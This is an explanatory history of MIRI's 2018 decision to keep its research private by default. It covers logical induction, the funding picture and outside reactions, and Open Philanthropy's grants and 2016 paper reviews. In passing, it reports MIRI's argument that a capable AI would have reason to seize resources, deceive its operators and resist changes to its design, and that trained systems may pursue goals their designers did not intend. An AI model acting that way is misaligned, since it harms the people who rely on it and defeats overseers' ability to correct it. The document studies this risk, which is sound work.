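# Funding research that donors could not read: MIRI's nondisclosure policy of 2018 and its funders

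## MIRI, its research and its funders before the policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that researches AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue goals good for people. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private unless it explicitly decided to release it. MIRI depends on grants and donations, so its supporters had to choose whether to fund theoretical work they could not read. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and a smaller charity, the Long-Term Future Fund, kept funding MIRI. In December 2020 MIRI told its supporters that the private research had largely failed.

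Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, according to Timelines' online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. For years it put much of its effort into outreach, including an annual conference. Yudkowsky also started LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning that brought the institute recruits. In 2013, under its director Luke Muehlhauser, the institute took its present name and turned to mathematical research. Nate Soares, who had been working at Google when he came to his first MIRI workshop, took over as executive director in June 2015. In the years that followed, donors were mainly backing his and Yudkowsky's judgement.

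### Why MIRI put theory first

In a MIRI research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They expected that systems would not be aligned by default. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a capable system would have reason to take resources that people use, deceive its operators and resist changes to its design.

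Soares and Fallenstein did not think testing alone could rule this out. Their example was a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell set a genetic algorithm, a program that evolves designs by variation and selection, to make an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks of the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified a signal from nearby computers. That solution would not have appeared in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. A much smarter system would have many more such solutions available, so they wanted a formal account of why the system should behave well, as well as tests.

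MIRI modeled its research on the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position before it. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching the tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but the idea made practical chess programs possible. MIRI thought that people still understood general intelligence about as poorly as Poe had understood computer chess. In *MIRI's Approach*, MIRI (2015) asked readers to imagine a computer the size of Jupiter and the simple goal of filling the universe with diamond. Nobody could write the program, because nobody knew how to build a model of the world in which a machine could reliably find the carbon atoms. MIRI looked for problems like this one, which unlimited computing power would not solve.

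Some readers doubted from the start that theory should come first. A commenter on the LessWrong post *MIRI's technical research agenda* was sceptical that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about the subject. Soares and Fallenstein granted that application has often come before theory, but claimed that certain insights must come first where mistakes can be fatal. That doesn't settle whether those insights can come first, and chess is a weak guide because Shannon knew exactly which game he was trying to solve.

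### Agent foundations, and one result

The research that came out of this agenda is called agent foundations, though Open Philanthropy called it "highly reliable agent design". It is mathematical work, mostly published, on how an ideal reasoner embedded in the world should think and decide. It covers, for instance, how an agent can model a world that contains the agent, and how it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

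MIRI wanted clearer concepts and did not expect to turn the answers directly into software. It later called this kind of work "deconfusion". In MIRI's November 2018 update, Nate Soares (2018) explained the word as becoming able to think about a topic without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was the question of what happens when one subtracts infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity". The question confused him when he was ten, and would have confused the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he could handle it, because he could learn the coherent concepts that later mathematicians such as Georg Cantor had worked out.

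MIRI's best-known attempt at deconfusion in this period was logical induction, a 2016 result about how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) introduced the topic by asking for the 10^100th digit of π. Most people, unable to work it out, would give each possible digit a one in ten chance. Standard probability theory does not allow this. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why, using the statement φ that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, because any statement implies a mathematical truth. A perfectly consistent reasoner must then be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has not calculated the digit.

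Their solution treats the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each statement φ is a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, which is its probability for φ that day. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction adds theorems to a list. Traders, which are computable strategies, see the prices and buy or sell shares. A trader *exploits* the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy (one that runs in polynomial time) exploits the market.

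Sensible beliefs follow because a lasting error would let some trader make a steady profit. If the price of φ swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 and sell it at 60, with no limit on its winnings and never more than one share at risk. No trader can do this against a logical inductor, so the price must settle. If φ and not-φ together kept costing less than a dollar, a trader could buy both and be sure of a dollar back without knowing what φ means. By a similar argument, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows, provided that no efficient method predicts the digits.

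Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet this standard. MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper* (2016), gave the example of a mathematician like Ramanujan, whose conjectures are hard to prove but keep turning out to be true. The algorithm learns to give them high probabilities well before it could verify them. In a shorter version of the work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that a good reasoner of this kind should have, many of them from earlier literature. They designed for two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and derived the other ten from the standard.

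Engineers do not use the algorithm, which its inventors called "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" because it wastes computing power, cannot be directed at a question the user chooses, and has no computable bound on how long its beliefs take to become good. They compared it with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of ideal prediction, which no computer can run. Solomonoff's basic recipe of consulting many experts, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity has since become common in statistics and machine learning, and they hoped the ideas behind their algorithm would spread in the same way. Soares made a more modest claim, calling the result a clue to why people say "probably" about mathematics, which might matter because AI systems may come to reason in the same way.

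Theorists still use the idea. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to the problem of unproved statements, and applies it to an agent that must estimate whether another agent will cooperate before it can prove this. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), other researchers want estimates that rest on explicit heuristic arguments, whereas a logical inductor gives weight to whichever algorithms have done well so far. This is respectable continued use for a piece of theory, but it has not yet led to the practical methods that the Solomonoff comparison suggested.

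### Why the published work was already hard to judge

A donor could read all of this research and still not know what it was worth, because there was no benchmark to judge it against. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution to their problem. So MIRI rated its own progress. Its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) uses a scale from 1 ("limited" progress) to 5 ("sizable"), and gives the area containing logical induction a 5 for 2015, a 5 for 2016 and a 2 for 2017. The ratings reflect the staff's view of how important each year's main results were, and they leave out research that MIRI did not expect to publish soon.

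Few people could evaluate *Logical Induction*, which in full runs to more than 120 pages of logic, probability and computability theory. Even readers who follow the proofs must still judge whether the theorem helps with alignment, and that depends on whether they accept deconfusion as a goal. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, wrote in the 2018 update that without the concept she would find MIRI's efforts "mostly inane". Timelines records that Open Philanthropy had "strong reservations" about MIRI's papers in 2016, but a year later cited one machine learning researcher's very positive review of *Logical Induction* among its reasons for giving more.

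Waiting would not have helped much either. By MIRI's own count, 46 years passed between Shannon's chess paper and Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion. On that timescale, the donors of 2016 would not learn until the 2060s whether logical induction had mattered. Soares conceded that, for the moment, people had to judge progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. So even while MIRI published nearly everything, its funders relied heavily on its track record, using its past work and conduct to infer the quality of work they could not assess directly.

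### Who paid, and for what

MIRI's early money came from a few wealthy supporters and a larger group of small donors. The investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations in a drive that ended in early 2006, and remained an important funder until 2015. Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000 of donations in the winter of 2010–11. In 2014 Jed McCaleb, the creator of Ripple, gave about $500,000 worth of that company's cryptocurrency.

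The sums grew quickly after that. MIRI took in $1.58 million in 2015 and $2.29 million in 2016, against budgets of $1.65 million and $1.75 million. It raised far more in 2017 than in any earlier year. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports $5,849,500 raised from 745 contributors and spending of just under $2.1 million. Cryptocurrency, then in a boom, made up about 42% of the contributions. An anonymous donor gave $1.01 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave $764,970.

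Open Philanthropy gave another $1.25 million that year, the first part of a three-year award of $3.75 million. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records the award as general support, which an organisation may spend as it sees fit. MIRI could therefore move the money into a new line of research, public or private, without asking anyone.

MIRI's income was nearly three times its spending, which raised the question of how much more money it could use well, or what charity evaluators call room for more funding. While MIRI needed a rare type of mathematician, it could not use much more. Its new projects relied far more on programming and experiment, and Soares believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to them. MIRI's case for more money therefore came to depend on these projects, the part of its work it was saying least about.

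### The research programme of 2017

MIRI announced new research directions in the spring of 2017, in *2017 Updates and Strategy*. Its senior staff had come to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to handle the full range of intellectual tasks, might arrive sooner than they had supposed. They still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035, but the shift led them to open some "very preliminary and exploratory" directions alongside agent foundations. This was the beginning of the 2017 research programme, a mostly private search for new foundations for building AI systems that can be aligned. The announcement gave no technical description of the programme.

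MIRI said it was keeping the work private because it was unsure how far the new ideas might overlap with research on making AI more powerful. It was worried about an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. In this case, MIRI might accidentally publish a capabilities insight, an idea that makes AI systems more powerful whether or not it makes them safer. Others might then reach AGI earlier, leaving less time for alignment research. Privacy would also spare researchers from weighing the dangers of each new result as they worked. According to Salamon, MIRI had earlier tried "paranoidly" to make sure that even logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it.

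In a footnote, MIRI also endorsed a general norm that research groups should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of publishing anything that might hasten AGI and, where they were uncertain enough, lean towards keeping it private unless they had strong reasons to share it. In the same footnote, MIRI noted that writing papers takes time, but conceded that the benefits of writing often outweigh this.

MIRI presented the arrangement at the time as provisional. The exploratory work would stay "non-public-facing at least through late 2017", and in the autumn MIRI would reconsider the size of the programme and whether to make projects public. Soares told readers to expect fewer new public results than in the two previous years. MIRI's public research then shrank further for an unrelated reason. In July 2017 MIRI cut back a second published agenda, on machine learning, after two of its researchers left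 and a third went on leave.

MIRI continued to keep some of its research private after the autumn. In November 2018 it wrote that since early 2017 it had been "increasingly adopting a policy of not disclosing many of our research results". Its record year for donations was therefore also its first year of substantial secrecy, and anyone who had read the spring announcement knew that some of the money would pay for work they might not see. The donations are weak evidence that donors approved of the secrecy, because many donors had just made a great deal of money in cryptocurrency, *Logical Induction* was barely a year old, and MIRI had so far described privacy only as a temporary measure for one part of its research.

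## The decision of November 2018 to keep research private

On 22 November 2018, MIRI turned this temporary measure into a general policy. Soares announced that most of what MIRI's researchers found would stay "internal-only" until the institute expressly chose to publish it. MIRI would usually release a result only if it expected some specific benefit to safety. It called research under this rule "nondisclosed-by-default".

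Under the rule, MIRI's researchers would keep a result inside the institute unless someone made a case for releasing it, whereas computer scientists normally publish unless they have a reason not to. Soares set no date for reviewing what MIRI held back, and he did not propose that anyone outside MIRI check its decisions. He warned of "potentially very long delays", because it can take years to find out where an insight leads.

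### What stayed public

MIRI continued to publish on agent foundations. In its newsletter that month, MIRI (2018) announced that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski had finished *Embedded Agency*, a series of posts that would serve as the main introduction to the subject. Garrabrant had also posted exercises on fixed point theorems for newcomers who wanted to learn the mathematics.

MIRI (2018) reported in a fundraising appeal the same month that two larger papers were in preparation. Soares was writing about "tiling agents", which build successors like themselves and need grounds for trusting those successors. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors were writing about inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system ends up with the goal its designers trained it to pursue.

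Researchers could also negotiate exceptions. When Hubinger joined MIRI in 2019, the institute agreed that his research would be public by default. He wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that making AGI safe would take the joint work of an entire field, which meant sharing research. He would still check each result for possible harm before publishing it.

A commenter on Hubinger's post described the policy as less strict than it sounded, because MIRI could publish a project without bureaucracy if everyone working on it thought it should obviously be public. But the commenter also thought that machine learning researchers, who have strong incentives to publish, would often be too quick to call their work safe. The policy was meant to relieve that pressure.

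An outsider could therefore infer little from MIRI's silence about a project. MIRI might have thought the results were dangerous or too rough to be useful, or decided that writing them up would take too long.

### What MIRI disclosed about the private work

Soares described the private work only in general terms. It grew out of ideas that he, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein had come up with, and Fallenstein had begun its forerunner about three years earlier.

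The most ambitious part was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind most modern machine learning. In gradient descent, a program measures how far a neural network's answers are from the right ones, slightly adjusts the many numbers inside the network to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, and they are hard to work out from the numbers.

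Soares thought that an AGI built on such principles would be too opaque to align, and he compared the danger to evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but the brains it built pursue things that used to go along with having descendants, and people can now get those things without the descendants, for example by using birth control. Gradient descent might likewise produce a very capable system whose goals differ from the ones its designers trained it for.

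MIRI wanted entirely new low-level foundations for optimisation, which people could understand and direct from the start. Soares wanted the new methods to apply as broadly as gradient descent, but he did not expect them to match existing machine learning on speed or ease of use, or to handle tasks like sorting cat pictures any time soon.

MIRI was also trying to work out how to make parts of a system's thinking transparent, so that a person could look at them and recognise them as thinking. Early AI programs were transparent in this way because programmers wrote their logical rules by hand, but MIRI did not want to go back to that approach. In other experiments, MIRI put alignment problems into software, choosing problems it considered deeper than any that researchers had tested this way before.

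The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. They often thought about the code in terms of type theory, which classifies the parts of a program so that a computer can catch many kinds of mistakes before the program runs. On 28 November MIRI announced that it had hired Edward Kmett, a Haskell developer.

Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the research to stall soon, and that some of the staff thought it might eventually lead to a way to tackle every basic problem in aligning an AI that performs limited tasks. While working mainly on the new ideas, he had also stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem. He said the paper would be out soon, or at least eventually.

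Readers could learn from this what kind of research MIRI was doing, but not whether it might succeed. Soares acknowledged that many ways of replacing gradient descent were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed" and said that MIRI believed its own could work. He withheld the details that others would have needed to judge whether it could. Rohin Shah wrote in the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of new research, that there was too little technical detail to say anything useful about the work.

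People outside MIRI could only guess at what it was researching. Rob Bensinger of MIRI shared the announcement on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), where the commenter Charlie Steiner wondered what an alternative to neural networks and gradient descent would even look like. Any program that recognises cats will be very complicated, whatever method produces it. Steiner suggested that one might break the complexity into pieces about the size of a human thought, with few connections between them. If MIRI had tried this and found that it failed, it could not have told Steiner without explicitly deciding to.

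Soares offered readers one rule of thumb, which was that anyone not excited by logical induction or functional decision theory (MIRI's account of how to choose when others can predict the choice) probably would not be excited by the new work either. This was sensible advice, but it meant relying on the published research, which readers already found hard to judge.

### Why MIRI thought it would work faster in private

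Most of MIRI's reasons for keeping its research private were about speed. Soares considered AGI a likely cause of existential catastrophe, and although he was unsure how much time was left, the pace of machine learning worried many of his colleagues. He concluded that "haste is essential". He also warned readers that he was explaining what he believed, not necessarily why, and wasn't trying to give an argument that would lead any rational person in his position to do the same. So it isn't quite fair to fault him for not proving his case, but donors and other researchers still had to decide how much weight to give his reasons, some of which are much better than others.

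Soares did not think outsiders would lose much, because MIRI's half-formed ideas were of little use to them and even people who had read its papers often misunderstood what the papers were for. He compared the research to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes. Faraday explored electromagnetism largely by intuition and filled hundreds of pages with details and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the same knowledge in a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations, and MIRI would try to spread its own ideas once they were similarly clear.

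This comparison partly undermines Soares's argument, because he says Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday's work. If Faraday had kept his notes private within a small institute, Maxwell could have read them only by working there. Although most readers can safely wait for the equations, nobody knows in advance which reader will write them.

Soares also gave a more recent example. He wrote that in 1998 even serious thinkers said confused things about the risks of AI, such as that people could simply unplug a dangerous machine. By 2018 a fourteen-year-old could avoid that confusion by reading *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. Machine learning researchers had begun to take the risk seriously only once the people worried about it could explain it coherently, and Soares inferred that MIRI should clarify its ideas first and persuade people later. He may be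 right about the order, but much of the confusion cleared up through public argument, on mailing lists and on LessWrong, so the example gives little support for doing the research in private.

Soares also cited focus, though not as a major consideration. He observed that people who did early work in a science were often solitary or far from other researchers, and could develop a new way of describing something without constantly translating it into everyone else's terms. Start-up founders had said something similar about working in secret before a launch.

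The argument persuaded Ben Pace, who commented on LessWrong that it made MIRI's decision look "quite sensible". Pace quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that working alone from 1945 to 1948 had taught him to trust his own questions over the consensus. Stories like this are weak evidence, because people remember those who worked alone and succeeded. Grothendieck also later joined the mathematical community, so his example fits a few years of isolation better than an open-ended policy.

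The most distinctive reason for the decision was to reduce self-censorship. MIRI's researchers knew that an idea about alignment might someday help someone build a more powerful AI. According to Soares, many of them avoided new ideas if they had not yet thought through that danger, and thinking it through took a lot of effort. A researcher who planned to publish everything was in effect looking only for ideas that were certainly safe, and would miss the much larger number that were probably safe. Soares suspected that these missed ideas might include most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for.

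Soares's evidence came from "closed" retreats and research rooms, where everyone understood that nobody would share the ideas outside, except perhaps after a long process and with everyone's active support. Researchers, including Soares, reported that they thought more freely there and that their brainstorming ranged further.

These reports are some evidence, since the researchers were in the best position to notice their own hesitation. Davidmanheim, a commenter on LessWrong, recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing in public how to prevent an attack in case they give someone the idea. The commenter wrote that separating what one thinks from what one says "imposes a real cost".

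But MIRI did not report running similar retreats without the promise of secrecy, and a few days of concentrated work with colleagues might make people feel freer anyway. The researchers also knew what the retreats were for. They were reporting on how their thinking felt, which does not show that it led to better results.

Even if the effect was real, it supports a narrower policy than the one MIRI adopted. To brainstorm freely, people need to know that nobody will publish their ideas before they have had a chance to consider the risks. MIRI could have promised them that and still reviewed each result for publication after, say, six months. Soares's description of the benefit is consistent with this narrower policy, since he said the new rule let researchers share an idea with each other first and worry about its dangers only before releasing it. MIRI needed its other reasons, especially its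 concern about capabilities, to justify holding most results back indefinitely.

### Whether an idea about alignment could make AI more powerful

Soares used two analogies to explain why it was hard to know in advance whether MIRI's work might produce a capabilities insight.

One was interval arithmetic. Computers store many numbers only approximately, and the small errors can build up over a calculation. In interval arithmetic, the computer replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. For a number between 3.9 and 4.1, it gives bounds of 1.974 and 2.025 for the square root, and the true answer is certain to fall between them. This doesn't make the calculation faster. People use it only to make sure that the error is no larger than they assumed. If ideas about alignment are like this, they make AI systems more trustworthy without making them more powerful, and MIRI ought to spread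 them as widely as it can.

The other was probability theory. Probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use them to think about their algorithms. Yet nobody can sort cat pictures with probability theory alone, and a programmer can build a neural network that sorts them while hardly thinking about probability. If MIRI's ideas turned out to be like this, publishing them might bring AGI closer, though the effect might come years later and by a route nobody at MIRI had foreseen.

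Soares could call the same ideas too rough to be useful and too risky to share because they might be useless to a machine learning engineer in 2018 and important to one in 2028. This possible delay also makes the worry hard to test. MIRI could not point to a dangerous result without giving it away, and a published result that had done no harm so far might still do harm later.

The worry is more plausible for the private work, given what MIRI disclosed about it, than it had been for logical induction. If MIRI had found a method of optimisation that applied as broadly as gradient descent, other researchers would have had an obvious interest in making it faster. But MIRI's staff also tended to worry too much. Soares admitted that they sometimes decided on reflection that a concern had been "paranoid or silly", and he thought one benefit of the policy was that they could now put off such concerns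 until someone wanted to publish.

The danger also depended on how soon AGI would arrive. Soares reasoned that if deep learning was already very close to AGI, MIRI's theories would have no time to influence how people made AI more powerful. They would matter mainly if someone could apply them directly to making deep learning systems safe. But people at MIRI disagreed about how much time was left, and he did not want to commit to a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

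That is a reasonable way to deal with uncertainty, but it means that two of MIRI's main reasons were strongest in different circumstances. MIRI most needed to hurry if AGI was close, but then leaks mattered less and the people building the systems needed to hear about any useful idea quickly. Its fear of advancing AI capabilities was strongest if AGI was decades away, in which case it had more time for outside criticism. The claim that researchers think better in private would apply either way, so it is unfortunate that MIRI had so little evidence for it.

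Some people in the field doubted that AGI would need deep new ideas. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued that people might build it soon by scaling up existing methods, and that researchers should therefore try to align those methods. Shah agreed strongly. On this view, MIRI's theories were less likely to speed up AGI, and anyone building it was less likely to use MIRI's alternative to gradient descent. A LessWrong commenter, rk, asked whether someone unsure which view was right could support both approaches, sharing fundamental work on intelligence cautiously while publishing research that was useful only for aligning existing kinds of system. Hubinger's later arrangement with MIRI came close to this.

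MIRI also expected to make better decisions about publication later. By waiting, it could still develop the safer ideas first, or share a finding only with other safety groups it trusted. It could not take back a paper once it was published. Soares accepted that waiting would give other people less time to build on a result, and that they might waste effort rediscovering it. He did not estimate how these drawbacks compared with the benefits.

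In the discussion of an appeal for donations by MIRI (2025), an employee recalled that the institute had kept its research private for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence. That was only one of several reasons Soares gave in 2018, and he spent at least as much time on the others.

### What MIRI expected to lose

Soares conceded that the policy would have substantial costs, and he listed five:

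- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, because it would have fewer chances to try out working with people.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would get less useful feedback from visitors and from scientists in other places.
- It would find it harder to raise money, since prospective donors would have more trouble knowing whether the work was worth supporting.
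- Keeping secrets would bring social costs and extra administration.

MIRI intended to reduce the policy's harm to recruitment. It was running four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, and had taken six interns and thirty summer fellows the previous summer. Soares was not very worried that the policy would slow down researchers elsewhere, because he did not think they were getting much from MIRI's unfinished ideas. He expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks, including lost donations, more or less in full.

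These costs had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, but two things had since changed. MIRI used to think it was especially well placed to draw attention to the risks of AI, but after a conference in Puerto Rico in 2015 many other people had taken up that work. Money was also less of a constraint, though still something of one.

The figures in MIRI's fundraising appeal support the remark about money. MIRI had raised about $4.3 million between January and 25 November 2018. It expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019, up from $3.5 million in 2018, and had enough reserves for about a year and a half at that rate. Its fundraising targets for the rest of the year were $500,000 and $1.2 million. In his newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark (2018), then policy director at OpenAI, noted that the previous year's cryptocurrency gifts were helping MIRI plan for the long term.

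Donors who gave while MIRI was publishing most of its work had made it easier for MIRI to stop publishing. Few research groups could have accepted the loss of outside support, and MIRI was still asking the public for money in November 2018. Soares said the policy would make it harder for donors to decide whether to give, but he did not offer them a substitute for reading the research, such as a confidential review by an outside expert.

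### How other people reacted

In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, Axios (2018) reported that MIRI was the first prominent group to stop publishing all of its findings openly. Axios, which had covered earlier debates about how openly researchers should share potentially dangerous work, called MIRI's decision the most extreme reaction it had seen.

Clark was more sympathetic. Under the heading "Secrecy is not so crazy", he wrote that many AI researchers were privately wondering when they should hold research back. Some worried that people would misuse harmless inventions, and others about powerful and unsafe systems in the longer run. OpenAI had said in its charter that April that it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security. Clark told Axios that MIRI's step was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences.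 MIRI controlled most of that data, however. Outsiders could see how the policy affected its hiring and fundraising, but they would have to rely on what MIRI chose to tell them about the effect on its research.

People who worked on alignment tended to accept MIRI's reasoning but regret the result. Shah thought the policy was reasonable given MIRI's general outlook, though he said he had not thought about it much. He doubted part of that outlook because he was either less hopeful than MIRI about deconfusion or more hopeful about succeeding with existing concepts. Pace considered the policy "a very bad strategy" for outreach and building the field, but thought it made sense for an institute that had decided to focus on research.

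Donald Hobson pointed out on LessWrong that Soares had left out future researchers. Hobson thought AGI was probably far enough away that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs had not yet entered the field. Someone who might join MIRI in five years would want to read its work now, to find out whether they were suited to it and to start thinking along the right lines. Hobson did not expect MIRI to broadcast its private conversations, but suggested that it post rough notes once it was confident they were safe. Dedicated readers would get through them even if nobody had time to turn them into papers.

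*Embedded Agency* and Garrabrant's exercises gave potential recruits some material to study, but only on agent foundations. MIRI wanted to hire most of its new staff for the private research, which newcomers could not study in advance. Soares said that recruits' taste in research no longer had to match MIRI's as closely, which would have made this less of a problem.

A commenter called TurnTrout planned to write a dissertation on how to limit an AI's impact on the world. TurnTrout understood the reasons for the policy and thought it might be beneficial, but worried about duplicating insights that MIRI already had, which would be frustrating. Soares had acknowledged in the announcement that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with outsiders working on the same problems, which he considered a real drawback. He invited such people to get in touch or to consider joining MIRI. MIRI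 required people to be in Berkeley to work on its most exciting projects, so the invitation might help someone who was free to move there.

The same problem applies to ideas that fail. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that in some areas nobody outside MIRI really knows what it has tried, or why it did or didn't work. An approach that leads nowhere is less likely to help anyone build a more powerful AI, so the case for keeping it secret is weaker, and an account of the failure could still save another researcher months of work. A method that fails to make a system safe may still make it more capable, but MIRI could have checked each failed method for that risk.

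John Maxwell, another commenter, thought the field would benefit from several independent safety teams, and compared this to an engineering practice at NASA. Three teams write the same software separately, and the spacecraft uses the majority result when the programs disagree, because all three are unlikely to have a bug in the same place. Secrecy might help a team stay independent. But the method also requires someone to compare the results, and Maxwell hoped researchers would combine the strengths of different approaches, which they could not do with an approach they had never seen.

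Maxwell also tried to clear up a confusion in the announcement over the word "optimisation". Machine learning researchers use it to mean finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function. MIRI sometimes used it this way and sometimes to mean an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought that the two meanings had little in common and that using one word for both made MIRI's problems look more confusing than they were. Optimisation was a central concept in the research, and Soares had written that he could not explain what he meant by it without taking care to avoid nonsense. Maxwell could criticise the concept only because Soares had used the word in public.

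## Open Philanthropy's grants from 2016 to 2020

Open Philanthropy started funding MIRI while it could still read the research. In 2016 it organised a careful review of five of MIRI's results, and most of the reviewers were unimpressed. It funded MIRI anyway. It awarded MIRI $14.8 million from 2016 to 2020, about 70% of it after MIRI adopted the nondisclosure policy in 2018. Open Philanthropy's main funders were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

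| Awarded | Amount | Period | Main reason Open Philanthropy gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | MIRI's past influence and possible future value, despite doubts about its papers |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | A very positive review of logical induction |
| 2018 | $150,000 | Single project | MIRI's project to retrain people for AI safety |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Much the same pros and cons as before |
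| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Much the same pros and cons as before |

### The review of 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Nick Beckstead led the investigation. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and what it had to do with making AI safer. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for noteworthy results from the previous eighteen months and reviewed these five:

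- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which built a way for proof-checking software to reason about its own proofs.
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy on how to define a good approximate answer to a hard computation.
- *Inductive Coherence*, on giving probabilities to mathematical statements in a way that respects the logical relations between them.
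- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, on learning to predict answers that may take arbitrarily long to arrive.
- The result on logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

Open Philanthropy asked for work by newer staff because a larger grant would mostly pay for new hires. This also helped it avoid older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors. The others were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of the advisors reviewed each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers.

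Beckstead wanted the outsiders to judge how sound, new, difficult and significant the results were as computer science. He asked the advisors how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, and whether more results like them would reduce the risks from AI.

MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the logical induction result confidential, so no outsider reviewed it. MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano, who each wrote a review. Open Philanthropy had therefore evaluated a confidential result two years before the nondisclosure policy. It considered this worse than reading a paper, and said it would remain substantially uncertain about the result until MIRI had written it up.

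The paper by Fallenstein and Kumar did best. It concerns a program that installs a new version of itself only after proving that version acceptable. Kurt Gödel showed that a sufficiently general and consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency, which seems to prevent the program from fully trusting a successor that reasons as it does. Fallenstein and Kumar's software allows limited trust. A system that can go through *n* rounds of checking can approve a successor that can go through *n* − 1. Each extra round requires a stronger assumption about the existence of very large infinite sets.

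In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project, and noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a real program that updates itself. Two of the advisors could follow what Fallenstein and Kumar had done but doubted that it mattered. One found the work impressive but was "really unexcited about this as safety research", because future AI systems would probably rely on rules of thumb rather than reason mainly by proving theorems. The other called it a meaningful step towards solving a problem that practical systems probably wouldn't have.

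Reviewers thought less of the papers on probability. One outside reviewer found gaps in the main proof of *Asymptotic Convergence* and expected them to take considerable effort to fix. Another wrote that the paper added very little to what people already knew. An outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* liked the general area but thought MIRI's researchers, though smart, lacked the instincts of computer scientists.

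In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with many of the criticisms. Before the reviews began, he had sent Beckstead predictions that gave the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar a 10% chance of a good outside review and *Asymptotic Convergence* an 8% chance. The second prediction was more accurate. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect. After the reviewer pointed out the gaps, he conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

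Soares argued that the two probability papers were interesting mainly for how they fitted together. The method in *Inductive Coherence* assigns probabilities that follow logical relations, so the probabilities of two claims that cannot both be true add up to no more than 1. The method in *Asymptotic Convergence* assigns probabilities that follow observed patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. MIRI found that the simplest ways of doing both were incompatible, and its attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction.

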